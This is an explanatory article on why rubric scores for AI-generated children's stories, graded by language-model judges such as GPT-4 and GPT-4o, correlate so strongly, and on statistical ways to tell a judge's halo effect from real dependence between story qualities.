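# Why rubric scores for generated fiction correlate so strongly, and how to tell a halo effect from real dependence

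## How generated stories are scored, and how closely the scores move together

A rubric is a list of qualities that a judge scores separately in a piece of writing, as when a teacher gives an essay one mark for spelling, another for argument and another for style. Researchers who build language models now use rubrics to grade the stories their models write, because a story has no correct answer that a program could check. The judge may be a person, but when there are thousands of stories to grade, it is usually another language model. Each quality on the list, such as grammar or creativity, is a dimension of the rubric. Many rubrics also include an overall score, which either the judge gives directly or the researchers compute by averaging the dimension scores.

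The scores usually rise and fall together, so a story with a high score for creativity tends to have high scores for grammar and completeness too. This may be because good stories are good in many ways, or because the judge forms a single impression of each story and bases every score on it. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone who reads the sub-scores as a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses.

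### Grading by language model

To use a language model as a judge, a researcher sends it the story, a list of dimensions and a scale. The model replies with text that contains the scores, and a short program extracts them.

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) applied this method to very small models. To find out how small a language model can be and still write coherent English, they trained models with as few as one million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. Standard tests, which require a fixed answer, were of little use for such models, so they had GPT-4 grade the output as a teacher would grade a pupil's work.

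Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story beginnings by hand, many of which broke off mid-sentence. Each small model completed each beginning ten times. They gave GPT-4 the beginning and the completion, and told it that a student had written the completion as an exercise. GPT-4 first wrote a general assessment, then graded the completion out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning, and guessed the student's age. In one example, a girl decorates her room with things she has found in the attic, and a storm breaks. GPT-4 wrote that the completion didn't make enough use of the decorations, gave it 8 for grammar and 7 each for creativity and consistency, and guessed an age of 10 to 12. For models trained to follow instructions, Eldan and Li added a grade for whether the plot made sense.

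The method is attractive because it gives several scores instead of a single grade. From these scores, Eldan and Li concluded that grammar levels off early in training, and that small models can master it while consistency and creativity need larger ones. These conclusions depend on the grammar score measuring something different from the other scores.

### What a correlation measures

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two sets of scores follow each other along a straight line. It runs from −1 (one score always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement in rank and spacing). To compute it, take each story's distance from the average on the first score and multiply it by the same story's distance from the average on the second. Add up these products, then divide by a quantity that removes the units:

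r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a story's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of those scores over all the stories.

For example, Eldan and Li print GPT-4's grades for six models' completions of one story. In the story, a girl called Lucy is stuck on top of a wall after her ladder falls, and a park ranger calls out to her.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
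|---|---|---|---|
| 1M parameters, 8 layers | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5M, 8 layers | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 8.3M, 8 layers | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 28M, 8 layers | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 21M, 1 layer | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 33M, 2 layers | 7 | 6 | 4 |

In this table, grammar and consistency grades correlate at 0.92, while grammar and creativity grades correlate at exactly 0. The 21-million-parameter model got 8 for grammar and 3 for creativity, and the 2.5-million-parameter model got 5 and 6. Six completions are far too few to support a conclusion about GPT-4 as a judge, but they show that it can give very different grades for two dimensions in one reply.

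Most correlations between story scores fall between these extremes. One way to picture a correlation is by the chance that, of two stories drawn at random, the one that scores higher on the first dimension also scores higher on the second. That chance is 50 per cent if the scores are unrelated. If the scores follow bell curves, it is about 60 per cent at a correlation of 0.3, 67 per cent at 0.5 and 80 per cent at 0.8. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is 9, 25 and 64 per cent for these three correlations. Even a correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, leaves 36 per cent of the variation unaccounted for.

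The correlation also depends on whether it is computed across single stories (story-level) or across the average scores of the models that wrote them (model-level). The model-level correlation is often much higher. The blog post *TinyScale Lab Update* (2025) lists average grades from *TinyStories* by model size. Between the models with 1 million and 28 million parameters, creativity rises from 4.68 to 6.85, grammar from 6.14 to 8.34 and consistency from 4.45 to 8.95, with the 8-million-parameter model in between on all three. Averages like these correlate almost perfectly because larger models do better on every criterion, so they provide little evidence about whether the judge can tell a creative story from a grammatical one.

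### Terms for what lies behind the scores

Real dependence is correlation that exists in the stories themselves. Lucy is stuck in the ladder story, but in the smallest model's completion she offers to help the ranger, and the two go off to the park. A model that makes this kind of mistake is likely to write endings that are incomplete as well as inconsistent, and a careful judge would mark it down for both. The two scores would then correlate without any fault in the judging.

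The halo effect is the part of the correlation that comes from the judge. A judge charmed by a story about a talking pumpkin may give it an extra point for grammar, although its grammar is no better than that of a dull story. The judge's general impression can affect the score on every dimension, or one score can affect the next. Most sets of scores probably contain both a halo effect and real dependence between the dimensions, and it is hard to tell how much of the correlation comes from each.

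Two further terms describe evidence about what the scores measure. Convergent validity is evidence that different judges or methods agree when they measure the same thing, for example when human readers and a language model pick out the same stories as creative. Discriminant validity is evidence that scores meant to measure different things actually do. A rubric can have convergent validity without discriminant validity. For example, if two judges both score creativity by how much they like a story, and they like the same stories, their creativity scores will agree very well without measuring creativity.

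Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would recur if equivalent judges scored the same stories again. A reliable score can still be invalid, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. A score with low reliability is mostly noise, and noise lowers correlations. A low correlation between two dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the judge distinguished them, unless both scores are known to be reliable.

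### Regional TinyStories

Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025), in *Regional Tiny Stories*, took the method to Hindi, Marathi and Bengali. Their preprint, from April 2025, is the running example here because it reports correlations between the dimensions and interprets them. (The line of work has continued: Halder and Mukherjee (2026) have since built a collection of children's stories in 17 Indian languages.)

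Patil and colleagues trained small models from scratch to compare languages, training data and tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model. They used about two million stories per language, which GPT-4o-mini had written for children aged five to seven. Most of their detailed statistics concern one 54-million-parameter model per language. Each of these models wrote 3,000 stories, and GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as GPT-4o-mini, scored them from 1 to 10 on context awareness, completeness, grammar, fluency and creativity. The analysis adds a sixth, overall score.

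The preprint does not include the judge's prompt or state whether all six scores came from one request. Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) print the prompt in *Regional-TinyStories*, the conference version that followed in December. They sent GPT-4o the story and asked for five scores at once, in a short structured reply with no room for reasons. This is called joint scoring, while separate scoring uses a different request for each dimension. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so GPT-4o's earlier scores were part of its input when it wrote the later ones. They defined only context awareness, telling GPT-4o to assess strictly how well the middle and end of the story fitted its opening prompt. For the other four dimensions, they gave only the name and a reminder of the children's age. Eldan and Li, by contrast, had GPT-4 write an assessment before it gave any scores.

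The conference version adds that the 3,000 stories came from 1,000 opening prompts, each continued three times. The table below gives the averages, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) in brackets, and all the correlations that Patil and colleagues report in the preprint. For each language, they report correlations for four of the fifteen possible pairs of the six scores.

| | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi |
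|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean (standard deviation)** | | | |
| Context awareness | 7.73 (1.01) | 7.51 (1.11) | 7.25 (1.18) |
| Completeness | 7.78 (0.86) | 7.64 (0.85) | 7.41 (0.87) |
| Grammar | 8.91 (0.34) | 8.82 (0.42) | 8.72 (0.50) |
| Fluency | 8.55 (0.56) | 8.42 (0.59) | 8.11 (0.64) |
| Creativity | 7.81 (0.58) | 7.69 (0.59) | 7.55 (0.69) |
| Overall | 7.79 (0.52) | 7.68 (0.57) | 7.50 (0.67) |
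| **Correlation** | | | |
| Creativity and overall | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Grammar and overall | 0.69 | 0.71 | not reported |
| Completeness and fluency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Context and grammar | not reported | not reported | 0.78 |
| Context and completeness | 0.35 | 0.39 | not reported |
| Completeness and creativity | not reported | not reported | 0.49 |

These are story-level correlations within a single model's output, so differences in model size cannot have produced them. Context awareness and completeness correlate at only 0.35 across the 3,000 Hindi stories, but at 0.97 across the average scores of the eight Hindi models, as calculated from the preprint's results table.

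Patil and colleagues do not explain where the overall score in their correlations comes from. The conference version defines the overall score as the mean of the five dimensions, and the main results tables of the preprint fit that definition. For Hindi, they give 8.158, which is the mean of the five Hindi averages. But the statistical appendix, where the correlations appear, gives an overall score of 7.79 for the same model. The appendix score is about a third of a point below the mean of the dimensions in every language, so it cannot be that mean. GPT-4o may have given it directly, in answer to an earlier version of the prompt. The origin matters because an average correlates with each dimension it includes by arithmetic alone. If GPT-4o gave the score directly, the correlation reflects something about the judging or the stories.

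The Marathi correlations above also need some caution because they are based on the preprint's figures. The conference version reports different averages for the 54-million-parameter Marathi model. For example, average completeness is 8.13, compared with 7.41 in the preprint.

### What the authors made of the correlations

Patil and colleagues read the Hindi correlation of 0.73 as a sign that "creative elements substantially influenced holistic quality perceptions". For Bengali, where the correlation is 0.80, they suggest that creative expression was the main factor in how quality was judged, and they conclude that Bengali favours creativity. Yet the average creativity score is lower in Bengali than in Hindi, and the conclusion seems to rest on the correlation.

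These are causal claims, and a correlation cannot establish them. Swapping the two scores leaves r unchanged, so an r of 0.73 fits equally well whether creativity influenced GPT-4o's view of overall quality or that view influenced its creativity score. It also fits if neither score affected the other and both depended on something else in the story, such as whether the plot was coherent. The very small p-values in the preprint do not help to choose between these explanations. With 3,000 stories, a correlation of 0.06 would pass the threshold that Patil and colleagues use, and passing it means only that the correlation is unlikely to be zero.

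The same caution applies to the low correlations. In Hindi, context awareness and completeness correlate at 0.35, which Patil and colleagues take to suggest that the two "captured distinct dimensions of narrative quality". That may be right, and it would be evidence of discriminant validity. But context awareness was also the only dimension with its own instruction in the published prompt, which could have led GPT-4o to treat it separately. In Marathi, however, context awareness correlates at 0.78 with grammar, which has little obvious connection with keeping to an opening prompt. Patil and colleagues suggest a relationship specific to Marathi, but the cause could equally be how GPT-4o processes the language. The conference version of their paper lists unknown differences in the judges' command of the three languages as a limitation.

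The average scores for creativity and overall quality in the table are nearly the same, differing by 0.02 in Hindi, 0.01 in Bengali and 0.05 in Marathi. Their standard deviations are also close. This would be expected if GPT-4o scored one and then often repeated that number for the other.

The table allows a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o gave a story the same score for creativity and overall quality. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice the product of their correlation and the two standard deviations. For Hindi that is 0.34 + 0.27 − 0.44, or about 0.17. The average squared difference is also about 0.17, because the two average scores are almost equal. If the overall scores were whole numbers, as the dimension scores were, then scores that differed did so by at least one point, and the share of stories with different scores cannot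 exceed the average squared difference. GPT-4o would then have given matching scores to at least 83 per cent of the Hindi stories. The same calculation gives at least 86 per cent for Bengali and 79 per cent for Marathi.

This still does not prove that the judge copied one score from the other. Nearly all the scores are close to 8, and two unrelated scores bunched that tightly would match on perhaps half the stories by chance. Completeness also averages within a tenth of a point of the overall score in all three languages, so creativity is not unusual in this. Copying every time would produce a correlation of 1, well above the 0.73 to 0.80 in the table. Creativity and overall quality might also really be correlated in simple stories for young children.

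Patil and colleagues acknowledged that the preprint contained no human ratings. For the conference version, they had a second model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, score the same stories, and collected more than 650 ratings from over 100 speakers of the three languages. Both comparisons broadly reproduced the pattern of strong grammar and weaker context awareness, although the two model judges disagreed about which Marathi model was best overall. Agreement among the human readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.71 for Bengali, 0.67 for Hindi and only 0.33 for Marathi. The comparisons are useful evidence of convergent validity for the averages, but they do not settle whether GPT-4o's creativity score for a given story contains anything that its overall score does not. Judges can agree on which dimensions have high averages even if each lets a general impression influence every score.

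The correlations in the table are thus compatible with a judge who separates the dimensions well and with one who hardly separates them at all. A researcher would need more than these correlations to find out how much of the correlation comes from the stories and how much from the judge.

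## Why two scores can rise and fall together

A correlation between two dimensions can come from the writer, the story, the rubric or the judge. An able writer may do everything well. One quality of a story may depend on another, or the rubric may give two dimensions overlapping definitions. The judge may let one impression decide several scores. Statistical artefacts, such as scores bunched at the top of the scale, can also raise or lower the correlation.

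### Able writers

The simplest explanation is that writers differ in general ability. A model that has learned English well makes few grammatical mistakes, and it probably also keeps track of the characters and gives the story an ending. In *TinyStories*, the average grades all rose with model size, which fits this explanation.

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, provide large-scale evidence that ability in language models is general in this way. They ran 83 models on 67 existing creativity tests, grouped into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, storytelling, figurative language and humour. They averaged each model's results within each domain, then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for a set of correlations. A single factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation across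 the six domains. If every pair of domains were equally correlated, each correlation would be about 0.78.

A halo effect cannot explain all of this. Forty of the tests use a formula, such as an exact match or word overlap with a reference answer, instead of a judge's rating. When Beaty and colleagues analysed these tests alone, a single factor still accounted for 73.6 per cent of the variation. For the 23 tests with a language model as judge, the figure was 85.5 per cent. The judges may give certain models' style higher scores whatever the task, or, since the two sets contain different tests, the judged tests may have more in common.

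These correlations were measured across models and between different tasks, whereas a rubric scores several dimensions of the same story. They make real dependence likely when a researcher pools stories from several models, but they are much weaker evidence for the 3,000 Hindi stories of Patil and colleagues, which all came from one model. Differences between the opening prompts might have a similar effect in those stories, since a small model could do badly on every dimension after a confusing opening.

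General ability also seems to matter less among people than among models. Beaty and colleagues gave five creative tasks to people and models, and used software to score the answers for novelty and diversity. Consistency across tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for the models and 0.42 for the people. A researcher who finds strong correlations in stories by human writers therefore has less reason to attribute them to general ability.

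### Qualities that depend on one another

Scores can also correlate because a fault in one quality of a story can damage another. If the sentences are badly broken, a reader can't follow the plot and misses a clever twist.

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) make the stronger claim that the qualities of serious fiction are tightly coupled: the characters' psychology shapes the logic of events, which limits the tone, which shapes the theme. They therefore object to rubrics that score each quality separately and add the scores with fixed weights. A weighted sum has no term for how the qualities combine. A flat narrating voice might ruin a comic story and be right for one about grief, so no single weight for "voice" would suit both.

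Zou and Xu also describe a rubric of their own that failed. It had six main dimensions, each divided into two or three smaller ones, some of which they divided again. Their annotators could tell that a paragraph did not work as a whole but could not trace the problem to any one dimension, and the scores they gave when forced to choose one distorted their judgement. Zou and Xu blame the requirement to report on a fixed list of dimensions for every passage, and do not think that fewer dimensions would have helped.

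The point about weighted sums is a good one, but it concerns how qualities combine into overall quality and doesn't show that they correlate. Suspense may need both a clear threat and a hero the reader cares about, even if stories with a clear threat are no more likely than others to have such a hero. Contrary to what Zou and Xu say, a rubric also doesn't have to assume that its dimensions are independent. A teacher can give separate marks for spelling and argument while knowing that the two often go together.

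The failed rubric is also hard to interpret, because Zou and Xu report no figures for it and because annotators who had formed one overall impression and could not break it up would have had the same trouble. The annotators' difficulty could be a sign of a halo effect as easily as of coupling in the text. Zou and Xu then trained a model on experts' reasoning about craft, audience and real-world logic, and they argue that the training material must contain all three. They chose not to test this by removing one kind at a time because they reject separating them in principle. Their case for coupling is plausible but rests mainly on argument and experience.

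### Overlapping definitions

Two scores may correlate because their criteria partly overlap. Fluency, for example, often overlaps with grammar. Most people would hesitate to call a text fluent if it is full of grammatical errors, so a judge who scores the two separately will count some errors twice.

The size of this effect depends on how much the definitions overlap. Suppose a rubric defines fluency as half grammar and half rhythm, and that grammar and rhythm vary equally but are unrelated. Fluency and grammar will then correlate at 0.71, even if the judge makes no mistakes. If grammar makes up only a quarter of fluency, the correlation falls to 0.32.

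Dimensions can overlap in how a judge interprets them, even if their written definitions don't. Patil and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the names of four of their five dimensions, so the model had to supply its own definitions. A judge's tastes can have the same effect. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) illustrates this with an example about people. A football player may like men with a hearty, open manner and think brawny men good-looking, while a drama student prefers wit and a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each judge's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither rating has influenced the other. Similarly, a reader may look for surprising events under "creativity" and a fast pace under "fluency", and find that the same stories tend to have both.

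### The halo effect in human judges

The term "halo effect" comes from research on how people rate other people. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of the men under them. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports his finding that, in one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought the raters had formed a view of each man as rather good or rather inferior and let it "color the judgments of the qualities".

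Thorndike was suspicious of the ratings because the correlations were higher than the traits themselves seemed to justify, and too even. One would expect intelligence to have much less to do with physique than with leadership, but its correlations with the two differ by only 0.07. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how the traits are really related, and Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets' character to check it against.

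Nisbett and Wilson saw that correlations alone couldn't establish a halo effect, because people with pleasant personalities might really be better-looking on average. So they filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, and showed each of 118 students one of the films. He was warm and respectful toward his students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The viewers then rated how much they liked him, along with his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

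The students who saw the warm version liked him much more, rating him 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 among those who saw the cold version. Most of the warm group also found his appearance appealing, while most of the cold group found it irritating. The results for his mannerisms were similar. Half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but a large majority of the cold group found it irritating.

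He might have smiled more in the warm interview and really looked better. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. The difference in the main experiment must have come from what he said. Nisbett and Wilson could not check his accent with silent films, so that result is less secure.

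Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak and a strong form of the halo effect. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill in what they don't know, as when they guess a stranger's character from a photograph. In the strong form, the impression changes their view of something they can observe directly. The judge of a story has the whole text, so a halo effect on the grammar score would take the strong form. Creativity is vaguer and leaves more room for the weak form. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974), who gave male students an essay with a picture of its supposed author. The students rated the essay substantially higher if the picture showed an attractive woman, especially if the essay was poor.

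The students in the Belgian experiment did not notice that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Most said it had no effect, and those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Human judges may therefore be sincere but wrong about how they arrived at a score, which is a reason not to rely on asking them whether they kept the dimensions apart.

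### The trouble with measuring halo by correlation

Later researchers tried to divide the correlations into parts. William Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981) distinguished true halo, which comes from real relations between the qualities, from illusory halo, which comes from the rater. These correspond to real dependence and to the halo effect as defined here. Raters can produce illusory halo in several ways. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list three that Fisicaro and Lance had proposed in 1990:

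- A general impression affects every score.
- One striking feature, such as neat handwriting, affects the scores for everything else.
- The rater does not properly distinguish the criteria, perhaps because of tiredness or unfamiliar guidelines.

*A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal Models* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) reports that an earlier comparison of these accounts favoured the general impression.

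Researchers often measured halo by averaging the correlations between a rater's scores on different criteria, and treated a high average as a sign of error. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, objected that this average mixes true halo with illusory halo. They reviewed the evidence and found that the usual beliefs about halo, including that it is common, inflates correlations and does harm, were all either wrong or problematic. They asked applied researchers to stop using such measures as study outcomes. Eckes and Jin quote the 1993 paper's conclusion that "it is impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings".

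In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) had people rate sets of videotapes. The qualities being rated were strongly correlated in some sets and not in others. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations between the ratings, and the effect was reliable only when the differences were extreme. Raters overestimated the correlation between qualities only when the true correlation was small. A high correlation between ratings was therefore a poor guide to both the true correlation and the raters' error.

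Eckes and Jin think the 1993 conclusion is now too pessimistic, because newer statistical models can identify individual raters who show illusory halo. But these models require scores from several raters on criteria that differ in difficulty. They also don't justify inferring halo directly from the size of a correlation, the practice Murphy and colleagues criticised.

### What may carry over to language models

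Researchers already take precautions against halo effects in language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, has its model judges score one criterion at a time in its main experiments, citing Thorndike, Cooper and more recent findings on language models. Research on human raters suggests what to look for, but it doesn't show that a model's scores correlate for the same reasons.

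There is fairly good evidence that models use information about one dimension when they score another. In an example from Li and Chaturvedi (2026), *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Llama 3.3 had to score a news summary for relevance alone, but its reasoning included the criticism that the summary was disjointed and lacked a clear flow, which is a matter of coherence. To measure the problem, Li and Chaturvedi took texts that people had scored on several dimensions and split them by whether the human score for the dimension in question was close to the text's other scores or further away. A judge who lets other dimensions affect the score should agree with people less on the texts where it was further away.

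Li and Chaturvedi found significant gaps of this kind in most of their tests, which covered four kinds of text, including stories. The models scored each dimension separately, so earlier scores in the same reply cannot have caused the gaps. Errors in the human scores could account for some of them, because a score that is out of line with a text's other scores is more likely to be a mistake. But errors are probably not the whole cause. When Li and Chaturvedi ran the same check on a method that only tests whether each fact in a summary appears in the source, the gaps were less than half as large as those of the ordinary judges and were not significant.

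It is less clear whether models show more halo than people, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, leaves the question open. Its initial results suggested that models showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but when both were compared using the same scoring scheme, no model showed more than the more halo-prone of the human raters.

Of the three human processes, failure to distinguish the criteria applies most easily to models. A model that receives only the words "fluency" and "grammar" may treat them as near-synonyms, and we can explain this without assuming that the model has feelings or forms impressions. A striking feature such as polished prose could also affect all the scores. Tiredness and fading memory matter much less, because researchers can have a model judge each story in a new request.

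A general impression of the story could also make scores rise and fall together, but this is more of a conjecture. A language model processes the whole story before it writes a score, so it could form something like an overall estimate of quality and use it for each dimension, though correlated scores do not show that it does. It may also have learned the habit from people, since reviewers who love a book often praise everything about it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* that human biases enter models through training text and human feedback. They tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some models. But their tests concerned managers' decisions, and finding a bias in a model does not show how it got there.

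### What each explanation predicts

All these explanations predict a positive correlation, but they differ on what should happen to it when a researcher changes the writers, the stories, the rubric or the judge.

| Cause of the correlation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Able writers | The correlation is weaker among stories by writers of similar ability. |
| Qualities that depend on one another | The correlation remains when a different judge scores each dimension. Damage to one quality makes the other worse as well. |
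| Overlapping definitions | The correlation falls when the researcher removes the shared part from the definitions, although the stories stay the same. |
| General impression | Anything that makes the judge like the story more raises all the scores, even for qualities that have not changed. |
| One striking feature | A change to that feature moves the other scores, but changes to other qualities have little effect on the score for that feature. |
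| Failure to distinguish the dimensions | Clearer definitions and examples weaken the correlation, even if the original definitions did not overlap. |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. If a researcher adds grammatical errors to a story and the plot score falls, the judge may have let the grammar affect the plot score, or the errors may have made the plot hard to follow. The drop is evidence of a halo effect only if the plot is still clear.

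### Two ways to reach the same correlation

A simple model shows why it is hard to infer the cause of a correlation from its size. Suppose a judge scores each story for completeness and fluency, and each score is the sum of the story's true quality on that criterion, the judge's general impression of the story, and noise.

completeness score = aT₁ + bG + e₁

fluency score = aT₂ + bG + e₂

Here T₁ and T₂ are the true qualities, G is the judge's impression of the story, and e₁ and e₂ are noise. The numbers a and b set how strongly true quality and impression affect the scores, and in this model they are the same for both dimensions. The true qualities, the impression and the scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Then a² is the share of a score's variance that comes from true quality, b² is the share that comes from the impression,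 and the rest is noise.

On these scales, the correlation between the two scores is the average of their product. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term with T₁T₂, which averages a²ρ, where ρ is the true correlation between the qualities. The term with G² averages b². All the other terms average zero, because the model assumes that true quality, impression and noise are unrelated to one another. The result is:

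r = a²ρ + b²

In Patil and colleagues' Hindi stories, completeness and fluency scores correlate at 0.72. The table shows two sets of invented values that both give this correlation.

| | Real dependence | Halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share from true quality (a²) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Share from impression (b²) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Share from noise | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| True correlation (ρ) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Calculation | 0.80 × 0.90 + 0 | 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.58 |
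| Observed correlation (r) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the first case, the judge forms no general impression, and complete stories really do tend to be fluent. Each score is a good measure of its own quality, correlating with it at 0.89 (the square root of 0.80). In the second case, the qualities are only moderately related, and most of the observed correlation comes from the judge. Each score correlates at only 0.59 with the quality it should measure.

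Even with a strong halo effect, the second judge's sub-scores can still give some information about a story's relative strengths and weaknesses. The impression adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In the halo case, 75 per cent of the variance in that difference reflects a real difference between the two qualities. In the other case, the figure is only 29 per cent, because the qualities seldom differ much and there is more noise. These percentages depend on the invented values and on the assumption that the impression affects both scores equally.

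The formula also helps explain the results of Murphy and Reynolds. If true quality accounts for 35 per cent of the variance in the scores, raising ρ from 0 to 1 increases r by only 0.35. Noise pulls the observed correlation below the true one, so a halo effect makes r larger than ρ only if it adds more than the noise removes. This is easier when ρ is small, which is where Murphy and Reynolds found that raters overestimated the correlation. A lower correlation than expected therefore doesn't rule out a halo effect.

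The least realistic part of the model is the assumption that the judge's impression has nothing to do with true quality. Good stories usually make good impressions. If the impression correlates with the two true qualities at g₁ and g₂, the formula becomes:

r = a²ρ + b² + ab(g₁ + g₂)

The extra term depends on both the stories and the judge, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. An overall impression of this kind may even make specific scores more accurate, if it is a valid preview of them. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, makes this point with reference to Murphy and colleagues. For example, if good stories are usually fluent, a judge who is unsure whether a story is fluent might score it more accurately by considering how good the rest of it is.

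Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relation in performance ratings between the true correlations among the qualities and the size of the raters' halo error. This gives some support for letting ρ and b² vary separately, as the model does. It does not show that the raters' impressions were unrelated to how well people had performed.

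One correlation from one judge cannot show whether two scores rise and fall together because of real dependence or a halo effect, because even this simplified model has three unknowns, a², b² and ρ, and the correlation provides only one equation. A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with unrelated qualities (ρ = 0 and b² = 0.72) and with qualities that always go together (ρ = 1, a² = 0.72 and b² = 0). Having the same judge score the stories again would help estimate the noise, but if the judge's impressions recur, it would not separate them from true quality. A second judge with different impressions could help separate the two.

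## First checks on a table of scores

Before collecting new data, a researcher can compute the correlation between every pair of dimensions in the existing table, which takes minutes in a spreadsheet. *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect* (Sheppard, 2019) describes how a teacher did this. Sheppard had found correlations between dimensions as high as 0.96 in an earlier study of students' speech, and wondered whether ordinary classroom marks had the same problem.

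Sheppard collected 122 completed rubrics from an English course in which students led a class discussion. The rubric had five dimensions, and the highest of the ten pairwise correlations was 0.34, between the quality of a student's introduction and how comprehensible the student was. Sheppard concluded that halo effects had not played a strong role, and decided to ignore comprehensibility when marking introductions.

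Checking the correlations between scores is a sensible first step, but low correlations can also come from noisy scores or scores that hardly vary, and high ones can come from the way the scores are calculated. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. Sheppard recommends at least 50 rubrics, but with 50, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.68. With 400 stories, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.57.

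### Overall scores that contain the dimension

If the overall score is the mean of the dimensions, each dimension correlates with it partly because it is correlating with itself. Suppose a rubric has five dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair correlates at ρ. The covariance of one dimension with the sum of all five is 1 (from itself) plus 4ρ (from the other four). The variance of the sum is 5 + 20ρ. The correlation is therefore:

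r = (1 + 4ρ) / √(5 + 20ρ)

Dividing the sum of the five scores by five to get the mean does not change its correlation with each dimension. If the dimensions correlate at 0.5 with each other, each correlates at 3/√15, or 0.77, with the mean. Even if they are uncorrelated, each still correlates at 1/√5, or 0.45, with the mean, because the mean includes it.

A value of 0.77 is in the middle of the range that Patil and colleagues reported for creativity and overall quality, but creativity has no special role in this calculation.

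In practice, some dimensions vary more than others and so have more influence on the mean. If the five Hindi dimensions kept their standard deviations but were uncorrelated, context awareness would correlate at 0.64 with their mean and grammar at 0.21. If every pair correlated at 0.5, creativity would correlate at 0.75 with the mean and grammar at 0.70. Patil and colleagues report 0.73 for creativity and 0.69 for grammar.

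This would explain the Hindi figures if the overall score were a mean, but the overall score in their appendix is about a third of a point too low for that. It could still be a mean that a program rounded down to a whole number. Rounding down a mean of five whole numbers lowers it by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 of a point, which averages 0.4 if each is equally common. The gaps are 0.37 in Hindi, 0.34 in Bengali and 0.31 in Marathi. This is a conjecture, and GPT-4o may well have given the overall score directly.

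The remedy is to correlate each dimension with the mean of the other dimensions, leaving it out. In the example with correlations of 0.5, the result falls from 0.77 to 0.63, and with unrelated dimensions it falls from 0.45 to 0. A reader who has only published summaries can make the same correction with this formula:

corrected r = (r·s_T − s_i) / √(s_T² + s_i² − 2r·s_T·s_i)

Here r is the uncorrected correlation, s_i is the standard deviation of the dimension, and s_T is the standard deviation of the sum of all the dimensions (the standard deviation of their mean times the number of dimensions). The correction removes only the overlap that comes from including the dimension in the total. The remaining correlation of 0.63 could come from the stories or from the judge. If the judge gave the overall score directly, no correction is needed.

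### Scores that hardly vary

A correlation between two scores depends heavily on how much each one varies. The Hindi grammar scores have an average of 8.91 and a standard deviation of 0.34. From those two figures, you can work out that nearly every story got a 9, and how many did not.

At most 12.4 per cent of the stories, about 370 of the 3,000, can have had a score other than 9. GPT-4o gave whole numbers, so each of those scores was at least one point from 9, and its squared distance from 9 was at least 1. The average squared distance across all the stories is the variance of the scores plus the square of the gap between their average and 9, which is 0.34² + 0.09², or 0.124. If every score other than 9 was exactly one point away, about 320 stories got an 8 and 50 got a 10.

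The correlation of 0.69 between grammar and overall quality therefore rests on at most 370 stories. In the other stories, at least 2,630 of them, grammar doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything. Patil and colleagues wrote that grammatical accuracy "significantly contributed to quality judgments", but for most of the stories these scores provide no evidence either way. A straight-line prediction from the same figures lowers the overall score by about one point for each point lost on grammar. The correlation mainly shows that a minority of stories scored lower on both.

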